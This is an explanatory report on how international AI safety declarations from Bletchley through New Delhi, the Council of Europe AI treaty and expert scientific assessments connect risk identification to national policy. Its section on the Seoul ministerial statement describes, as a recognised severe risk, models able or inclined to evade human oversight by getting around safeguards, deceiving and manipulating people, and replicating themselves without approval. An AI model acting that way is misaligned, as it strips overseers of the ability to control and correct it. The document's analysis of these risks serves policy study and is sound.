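# How international AI safety statements link risk identification to national policy

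## What the statements are and the two-part agenda they set

An international AI safety statement is a text in which several governments, usually at a summit, declare shared views and intentions on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) without creating legal duties. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration, which twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) agreed to at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 November 2023. Their two-part agenda was to identify AI risks together, using shared evidence, and to write policy on those risks separately, each country under its own law. Governments have issued several more statements since. For all of them, it is an open question whether identifying risks together has any effect on national policy.

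A host government convenes the countries. The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit, and the UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries that agreed the Declaration. They agreed the text on the first day of a two-day summit, so officials had presumably settled most of the wording beforehand. AI companies and academics joined the talks, but only governments endorsed the Declaration. "Signatory" is a slightly loose word for these governments, because the version the UK government published, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has a list of "countries represented" at the end and no signatures. New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024, and its technology minister, Judith Collins,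 announced this in the government press statement *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

The main statements up to November 2026:

- 30 October 2023: the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted the Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- 1 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration and its two-part agenda.
- May 2024: governments at the Seoul summit issued a leaders' declaration and a ministerial statement, which introduced the category of "severe risks".
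- September 2024: United Nations members adopted the Global Digital Compact, part of the UN's mandate on AI governance in the timeline of its information centre, UNRIC, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.
- February 2025: governments at the Paris AI Action Summit issued a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the United States or the United Kingdom.
- February 2026: governments at the New Delhi summit issued a declaration centred on spreading the benefits of AI.
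- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in which leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, by the count of Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, asked for mandatory testing.
- 9 November 2026: nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, which appears in English as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

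### Soft law and the one AI treaty

Texts of this kind are soft law, meaning norms that states agree on and expect one another to follow, but that no court can enforce. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) gives the standard definition of a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law". States are legally bound to keep such agreements. A government that abandons a soft-law text may lose some standing with the other states, but they have no legal claim against it.

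Governments sometimes choose to make an agreement non-binding. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, circulated it at the United Nations but deliberately left it off the UN's register of treaties. The wording of the Bletchley Declaration reflects the same choice, as its signatories "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve" instead of using the "shall" found in treaties.

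There is one broad AI treaty to compare with the statements, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations.

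Article 16 of the Convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because these measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm, Article 16 creates a legal duty to have risk-based policy, meaning rules that get stricter as the likelihood and severity of harm increase. The measures must also include monitoring, written documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and again after a significant modification. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Other articles require each party to set up an independent oversight mechanism and to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

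The Convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Convention enters into force a little over three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

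Those dates largely explain why governments use soft law. The treaty negotiators started from a paper of December 2021, and almost five years later the treaty was still not in force, whereas the Bletchley Declaration took one summit. The treaty has also been signed by fewer of the countries that matter most for frontier AI. China and India took part at Bletchley but have not signed the treaty. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only seven have signed it in their own name (Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States), though the EU's signature covers its members on matters within the EU's powers.

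Still, the Convention is looser than the word "binding" suggests. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes a "margin of flexibility" in how each party carries out its duties. The phrase "adopt or maintain" means that a government can rely on laws it already has, and guidance and other non-binding administrative measures can also count. Each party declares how it will deal with private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the general AI law it passed in 2024; Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly; and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. It covers research on unreleased systems only where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, although much of the worry about frontier AI concerns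 such systems. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate or settle the matter by another peaceful means of their choice, and the treaty does not require them to go to an international court.

So governments under the treaty would keep much of the discretion they have under the Bletchley Declaration, but they could no longer do nothing and report nothing.

The Council of Europe lists the Bletchley Declaration among three political declarations with elements that "inspired" the treaty negotiations. The Council does not identify those elements, and the summit took place only about six months before its ministers adopted the treaty, so the influence was probably modest.

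### A close reading of the Bletchley agenda

The agenda applies to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The signatories also included narrow systems, built for one kind of task, where these have capabilities that could cause harm. It makes more sense to read "today" as a moving date, so that the frontier is always the leading group of models at the time. If "today" meant November 2023, a great many ordinary models of 2026 would qualify.

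The agenda consists of two bullet points. In one, the governments commit to "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern", building a scientific and evidence-based understanding of them, and keeping that understanding current as capabilities grow. Risk identification here means deciding which possible harms from AI deserve attention and describing how they could come about. The wording gives governments little room to avoid this commitment, since it doesn't include "as appropriate" or mention national conditions. The only limit is the phrase "of shared concern", which excludes dangers that worry only one government.

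The other bullet is on policy, and nearly every phrase gives the governments discretion. They commit to "building respective risk-based policies", each in its own country, with the aim of safety "in light of such risks". The words "such risks" link the two halves of the agenda by referring back to the risks that the governments have identified together. The link is loose, because a policy made "in light of" those risks has to take them into account but need not contain a rule for each one.

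"Respective" means that each government writes its own policy, without having to agree on a common rule or recognise another country's. Licensing advanced models and publishing voluntary guidance for developers would both qualify, provided that the strictness of each policy depends at least partly on risk.

"As appropriate" qualifies "collaborating", so each government judges for itself when working with the others on policy is worthwhile. The same phrase appears earlier in the Declaration, where the governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". There it qualifies only "act", not "identify" or "understand".

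The national-circumstances clause then lets each signatory adapt its policy to its own conditions and law: "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This gives governments two grounds for taking a different approach. Legal frameworks are fairly concrete. A federal government may lack the power to regulate some matter that belongs to its states, and an EU member has to fit its rules around EU law. "National circumstances" is not defined in the text and could cover the size of a country's AI industry, a shortage of people who can test models, or the priorities of the government in office. A government does not have to tell the others which ground it is relying on, or show that the difference follows from it.

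The same two grounds appear in an earlier passage, with a larger effect. There the signatories recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and that this could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This lets states classify risks differently, as well as respond differently to a risk they agree on. Suppose that two governments accept the same evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The text would allow one to put that risk in its highest class and require tests, and the other to rely on its existing biosecurity laws and create no AI risk class.

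The policy bullet gives the same two grounds for differing on frontier risks, so it makes little practical difference whether the freedom to classify also covers those risks. One could reasonably argue that this freedom was meant only for everyday matters such as hiring software or credit scoring, since the passage concerns "the broad range of risks posed by AI" and the signatories turn to frontier risks only afterwards.

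The agenda does not obviously permit a government to have no policy. A government with nothing in place has not built a "respective" policy, whatever its circumstances, and other governments could fairly tell it so, though they could do no more than that. The UK government nonetheless expected the summit's legacy to include "informing national and international risk-based policies across these countries", a claim about effects that evidence can test.

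### From a named risk to a national rule

Governments have to take five steps to turn a shared worry into a working rule. First they name the risk, and then they assess the evidence for it. Third, they set a threshold, which is a level of danger or capability that requires action, and a test for whether a model has reached it. Each government then makes a national rule and finally reports back, so that the others can see what it did and whether it worked. The Bletchley signatories and the treaty negotiators covered different steps.

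| Step | Bletchley Declaration | Framework Convention (not yet in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Governments do this together | Each party does this for itself |
| Assess the evidence | Governments build a shared understanding and support a research network | Each party makes its own assessment; parties exchange information |
| Set a threshold and test | Metrics and testing tools, with no threshold | Testing before first use "where appropriate", with no threshold |
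| Make a national rule | Each government builds its own policy, with no set content or deadline | Each party must adopt or maintain measures graded by risk |
| Report back | Blank | Each party must report within two years, then periodically |

The Declaration is most detailed on the opening steps. It names some risks, including deliberate misuse and problems of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It gives no procedure for adding or removing risks. The signatories promise to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research". A minister told the UK Parliament that the UK had separately announced a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the signatories do not specify how strong the evidence has to be before a government should act on it.

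The Declaration calls for "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing", and it gives the companies that develop frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But it sets no threshold for failing a test and no consequences for a model that fails, and neither does the treaty. Governments and companies could therefore test extensively, in full accord with the Declaration, without any test ever stopping a release.

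The two texts differ most on reporting. The Bletchley Declaration encourages "all relevant actors", in a passage about developers, to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. It does not ask governments for an equivalent account of the policies they have built. It sets no reporting format or review date and names no body to receive reports. The only dated follow-up is in the closing line, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

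## How the statements choose which risks to name

The Bletchley governments set no procedure for identifying risks, so the host of each summit proposes the topics, and the other governments comment on drafts until enough of them will endorse the text. This gives the host a lot of influence, which is probably the main reason the named risks changed so much between 2023 and 2026.

### The host's agenda

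The UK chose its two main risks before the delegations arrived at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide to the meeting, lists misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UK left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy.

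The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials prepared in October 2023, sorts the dangers under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It calls catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and says many experts think it very unlikely. On biological weapons, officials wrote that experts disagreed about the size of the danger, and that studies had not yet checked whether a model helps more than existing tools such as web search.

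The Declaration contains little of this doubt. The governments wrote that "substantial risks may arise" from misuse or problems of control, and that nobody fully understands the capabilities involved. The passage does not mention that many experts rejected one of the two risks.

The Declaration's list of risks differs from the host's. It has a passage on fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, all of which the signatories call "critically important". The UK had planned to leave most of these issues to other forums, so other governments probably asked for the passage. Job losses have their own heading in the discussion paper, but the Declaration does not mention them.

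Later hosts widened the agenda beyond safety. South Korea gave innovation and inclusion the same rank as safety, and its president at the time, Yoon Suk Yeol, said governments must balance AI's risks against its opportunities, as Asia Business Daily reported. France chose five topics for the Paris summit: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India organised the New Delhi summit around seven "chakras", or pillars. Only one, on trustworthy systems, is close to safety, and the others include skills, energy efficiency and access to computing resources.

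### Drafting by consensus

A government that dislikes a phrase can ask the host to delete it or soften it with a "may" or a "where appropriate", and can decline to endorse the text if the host refuses. A single objection can therefore remove a phrase if the host values that government's endorsement more than the phrase. Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted in a Euronews (2025) report on the Paris summit, said that the search for a common denominator among so many countries "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

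The Paris statement is the easiest to follow through this process because the Council of the EU, where the EU's member governments negotiate, keeps dated records. According to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the member governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. The Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and revised the text after their comments. According to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all delegations had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, before the summit opened on 10 February.

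Three versions of the text are public:

- a draft of 30 January, in Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter
- a version of 7 February, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)
- the final text, in Digital Watch's copy of the statement (2025)

The only sentence that uses the word "risks" is identical in all three versions. The drafters replaced one sentence on global governance in the February version, then restored the original. They also added a footnote, missing from the leaked copy, that restricts the statement to civil uses of AI.

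This suggests that frontier risks were missing from the Paris text because of the hosts' choices, not because of a late objection. Transformer reports that the French summit chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Objections may have weakened the rest of the statement. Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafts scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance.

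The New Delhi text was also ready before the leaders met. A revised draft of 10 February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final declaration only in small spelling and grammar corrections.

### The wording of the four texts

The Seoul summit produced two main texts, and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both. The Seoul Declaration, which leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May 2024, mentions a "broad range of risks" without naming any. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later, and it does name risks. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains the full text of the New Delhi declaration and a list of endorsing countries.

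| Text | Risks named | Strength of the verbs | What governments undertake | Who signed or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; separately, bias, privacy and other present harms | Risks "may arise"; governments "resolve" to cooperate | To identify risks together and build their own risk-based policies | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
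| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Risks "could be posed"; governments "recognize" a role and "plan" to work together | To set up frameworks for frontier risks, promote external evaluations and work on thresholds | 27 countries and the EU; Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed Bletchley but are not on this list |
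| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity"; also worries about market concentration, energy use and jobs | Governments "will keep addressing" the risks and "recognize the need" for knowledge | To study energy and jobs, support public-interest AI and start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | 57 to 60 countries, including China; the US and UK stayed out |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; only "potential security aspects" | Governments "recognize" and "take note" | Nothing on any specific risk | 89 countries and two organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia |

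Sources differ on how many countries signed the Paris statement. Digital Watch lists 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, and 15 organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments.

The different figures for how many joined the New Delhi declaration can be reconciled. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February 2026. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The total of 91 is therefore 89 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

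The strongest verb in the Seoul Ministerial Statement is "committed", and ministers used it only under the headings of innovation and inclusivity, where they are "committed" to supporting AI-driven innovation and promoting AI education. Under safety they "recognize", "acknowledge", "encourage" and "plan". But *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The statement, rather than the press release, shows what governments promised.

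### From domains to capabilities in Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement describes risk more precisely than the other three statements, although its verbs are weak. At Bletchley the governments had named domains, such as biotechnology. A tester learns very little from this, because a model can help with biotechnology in thousands of ways, nearly all of them welcome. In Seoul the ministers described a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the risk would be severe without appropriate mitigations. A tester can at least begin to check for this capability by comparing how far people get towards a weapon with and without the model.

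The ministers did the same for loss of control. Bletchley's "unintended issues of control" became a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might be able to deceive its overseers but never do so, or it might keep trying and fail, so a test for capability would miss propensity, and vice versa. Their examples of evasion were getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. The last phrase means that a system keeps itself running, copies itself and adjusts to new conditions. It also appears in the UK's discussion paper, but researchers were already using it, so the paper may not be the direct source. Officials wrote in the paper that no AI system of the time could do this, and seven months later 27 countries agreed a list of severe risks that included it.

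Seoul's list of severe risks is more precise than Bletchley's, but shorter. It omits disinformation and cybersecurity, the latter being one of Bletchley's two areas of special concern. The list gives examples and does not rule out other risks, but a government that wanted to leave cyber attacks out of its policy could cite the omission. The phrase "non-state actors" also leaves out weapons programmes run by states. The ministers limited their role in setting up frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" models, so a government could exempt a model that a company uses only internally. Their sentence on external evaluations doesn't have this limit.

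The paragraph on evading oversight includes a hedge that the paragraph on weapons does not. Ministers noted the importance of "gathering further empirical data" on highly autonomous systems, while accepting that they had to prevent misuse and misalignment. The hedge fits the state of the evidence in 2024, though it may also have been needed to secure someone's agreement.

China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its reasons are unclear. China had accepted at Bletchley that misuse and problems of control could do catastrophic harm, so the risks themselves were probably not the obstacle. Ministers in Seoul recognised a role in promoting external evaluations of models developed in their own countries, which matters much more to a country with leading developers.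 But Brazil and Ireland were also missing, and Ireland was covered by the EU's signature anyway, so a country's absence need not mean that it objected to anything.

### Paris, New Delhi and the missing signatures

The hosts of the Paris summit shifted the focus to inclusion and sustainability. In the summit statement, governments praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but they described no dangerous capability and did not mention thresholds. The summit programme had the same focus. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the organisers left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

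The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons, so the best evidence of them is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vance said "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that AI must stay free from ideological bias. Vance also warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes, apparently meaning China, which did sign.

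The UK had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text was too weak. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a member of the House of Lords, wrote that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

The US and the UK both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so its text can be checked against the reasons each had given. It is consistent with the American reasons. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, the signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty", and the closest the text comes to regulation is "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". It is harder to reconcile with the British reasons, because it is no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement and on security says only that deepening the governments'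 understanding "remains important". Either the UK had changed its mind about what a statement needs, or its stated reasons were incomplete. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the Paris summit that if the US declined to sign, the UK should strongly consider declining too. Staying close to Washington is a plausible motive, but nobody in the British government gave it as one.

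The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. Yet of the 28 countries that had agreed at Bletchley that AI could cause catastrophic harm, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration. They may still have believed in that danger, since a government gives up nothing by endorsing a text that omits a risk, and loss of control was back in the statements by the autumn of 2026.

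The host's agenda explains which risks a statement names better than the number of signatories does. The four texts in the table roughly fit a pattern in which more signatories mean vaguer risks, but the Seoul Declaration had only eleven parties and named no specific risk.

### Frontier risks against present harms

Some critics objected to the focus on frontier AI before the Bletchley summit. When four AI companies launched an industry body in July 2023, they defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this a "moving-target term" that excludes existing models from regulation. Other critics thought the companies wanted to postpone regulation of the products they were already selling. Strait's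 criticism fits the companies' definition better than the Bletchley one, in which governments wrote "match or exceed" and so included the leading models already on sale. It still has some force, because most of the AI systems that screen job applicants or decide on loans are far less advanced than frontier models.

A broader form of the complaint is that frontier risks crowd out the harms AI is doing now. The Bletchley text partly supports this. Its signatories affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing bias, privacy and other current issues, but left them out of the work agenda.

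If frontier risks had been crowding out present harms, though, those harms should have received more attention once a host dropped frontier risks. Paris was close to a test of this. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the move away from AI safety "welcome". But the Paris text does not mention bias, discrimination or privacy, all of which the UK's discussion paper had covered, and neither does the New Delhi text. On jobs and energy, governments in Paris promised observatories to gather knowledge but set no limits on anyone. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of current harms at the summit as "notably muted". The texts are therefore evidence against crowding out, since both kinds of harm received less attention when hosts turned to investment and access.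 The texts can't show whether frontier risks took money or officials' time away from present harms, which is the more serious version of the complaint.

Critics also say that a small group of rich countries chose the risks for everyone, but Bletchley was more mixed than that. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names nine participating countries that belonged to none of the main groups in which governments discussed AI, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. All four later agreed to Seoul's list of severe risks, so frontier risk is not a concern of rich countries alone. However, only three African countries endorsed the Bletchley text, compared with twelve on the embassy's list for New Delhi, where the subjects were affordable access, skills and infrastructure. India's choices as host account for some of that change. It is still reasonable to think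 that a larger group of developing countries at Bletchley would have asked for a different agenda.

The UK defended its short list by saying that other bodies were already working on wider harms and that a useful discussion had to be "small and focused". This overstated the progress elsewhere, since one of the bodies it named was the Council of Europe, whose treaty was still not in force three years later. The summits also weaken the argument that shared concern requires a short list. Both the US and China accepted Bletchley's long list, which included frontier risks and present harms, but China did not accept Seoul's shorter one. A short list does seem to allow more detail. Ministers in Seoul described two kinds of severe risk well enough for someone to start designing a test.

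## How scientific assessments are made for governments

In Seoul, ministers described capabilities that would make a model a severe risk, but someone still has to determine whether models have them. Governments can now draw on two standing scientific assessments, in which independent experts review the evidence without recommending policies. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The other comes from a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025. In both, the experts decide the content and governments can only comment on it. In climate science assessments, by contrast, governments approve the summaries line by line.

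### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) organises the evidence around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do now and how that might change, what emerging risks it poses, and what methods exist for managing those risks and how well they work. General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, and "emerging risks" are those that arise at the frontier of their capabilities. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.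 The 2026 edition omits these, partly to complement the UN panel's broader assessment.

Governments take part mainly through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate. The report lists the nominators as 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. China and India are on the list, but the United States is not. The US absence probably did little harm to the science, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the report, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It matters more politically, because most of those companies answer to the US government.

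More than thirty people write the text, led by Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. They send early drafts to specialists in each subject, then a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". Here the scientists decide what is appropriate, whereas governments decide when the same phrase appears in the summit texts. The government nominees provide "technical feedback only", so a government can point out an error or dispute an interpretation, but it cannot remove a sentence.

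The UK is closer to the process than other governments. Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work for its AI Security Institute, the public body that tests advanced models, and the British Crown owns the copyright. This gives the UK no formal say over the findings, but that might not reassure a government already suspicious of British motives.

In the 2025 edition, the contributors stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both editions have a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Where experts disagree, the writers mostly describe the rival positions. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to make up for lost work, and others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. For the period up to 2030, the writers use four OECD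 scenarios ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. A minister can learn from this where experts disagree, but not how many take each side.

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of it soon became outdated. The report says that in 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It also judges that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control.

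Bengio's team tries to keep up by publishing shorter updates between editions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) reproduces the update of 25 November 2025, which covers technical safeguards and risk management. AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

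The writers make no specific policy recommendations. For instance, they tell governments that safety tests before release have become less reliable, but they do not recommend that anyone delay a release because of it. This restraint probably helps keep countries as different as China, India and the UK involved.

It also makes the report easy for governments to praise and then ignore. In forewords to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and drew attention to dangerous capability thresholds, and the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report. Both governments then endorsed a summit declaration that did not address the report's subject.

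### The UN's scientific panel

UN members decided to create a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then spent months negotiating its terms. A draft of 4 June 2025 added that the panel's reports must be non-prescriptive, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, an account by CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. The UN General Assembly adopted the final terms without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may also issue thematic briefs. It may not deal with military AI.

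The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appointed. Governments could nominate candidates, but no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

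Governments had agreed on the panel's rules by consensus, but not on its members. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the General Assembly appointed the list of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The vote was on the whole list, so no government could reject one expert without opposing the other 39. Two Americans are on the panel despite their government's vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate called the panel and its associated Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and that Ukraine suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. It also reports that the UK's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of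 opinion, and to publish those procedures.

The members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Drafters from the UN's own university helped them and reported to the panel on matters of content. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, contributed money or support in kind. The members called the report preliminary, which seems right because they had only three months to produce it. They issued a brief in September 2026 and plan a comprehensive report for 2027.

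Resolution 79/325 does not provide for governments to approve the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. In its *Preliminary Report*, the panel also offers to take on new tasks that governments set. Governments can therefore influence what the panel studies next, but not its findings. They also have some control over the panel itself, because the Assembly appoints its members and can decide whether it continues when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

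The members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Forty people from many disciplines, with three months to write, could hardly have promised more. But readers cannot tell how much support any particular sentence had, and the UK had asked for something clearer. The members are more precise about their doubts, listing seven subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is the misuse of chemistry and biology by non-state actors. They write that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to make a bioengineered agent, but that the actual extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood".

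In places the panel comes close to recommending policy. It says a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures such as codes of ethics and technical standards. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, developers and scientists. Other experts could reasonably disagree with both statements, and support for a bigger UN role carries less weight coming from a UN body.

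The rule against prescribing also does not apply to the people who present the report. In a United Nations press release (2026), Guterres urged leaders to use the evidence "to act together, and without delay".

### What the experts found about the evidence

Both groups warn governments that the evidence is thin and describe an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. They attribute the problem partly to who holds the data. According to the UN Panel, companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models. Except where laws require disclosure, government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". Unlike medicines and aircraft, AI models do not go through standardised tests by independent bodies, so confidence in their safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

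Bengio and colleagues write that developers have an incentive to keep important information to themselves, and that the pace of development can lead them to put speed ahead of managing risk.

A lack of data also limits the assessments. Both groups review existing research, so they can identify gaps in the evidence but can't fill them. Resolution 79/325 gives the UN Panel no power to demand test results from a company.

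The UN Panel writes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves, without standard evaluations or outside verification. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. So a government that wants to base its rules on an existing threshold will usually have to start from one chosen by a company it would regulate.

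Another weakness is that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies tend to cover advanced economies, large firms and formal work. The UN Panel gives an example of how results can differ even between rich countries. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers only young workers, but a labour minister in Kenya or Indonesia should still be cautious about applying either result.

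Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local kinds of abuse, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". A government in the region that relied on English-language tests would probably overestimate how safe a model is for its own people. Because a risk can be greater in one country than in another, there is a good scientific argument for the national-circumstances clause at Bletchley, but only where a government can show such a difference.

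The UN Panel can say even less about which policies work. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they are fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely assessed for their real-world effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. This may be the most awkward finding in either report for a government writing risk-based policy, because the experts can help it identify dangers but have little evidence on which remedies to choose.

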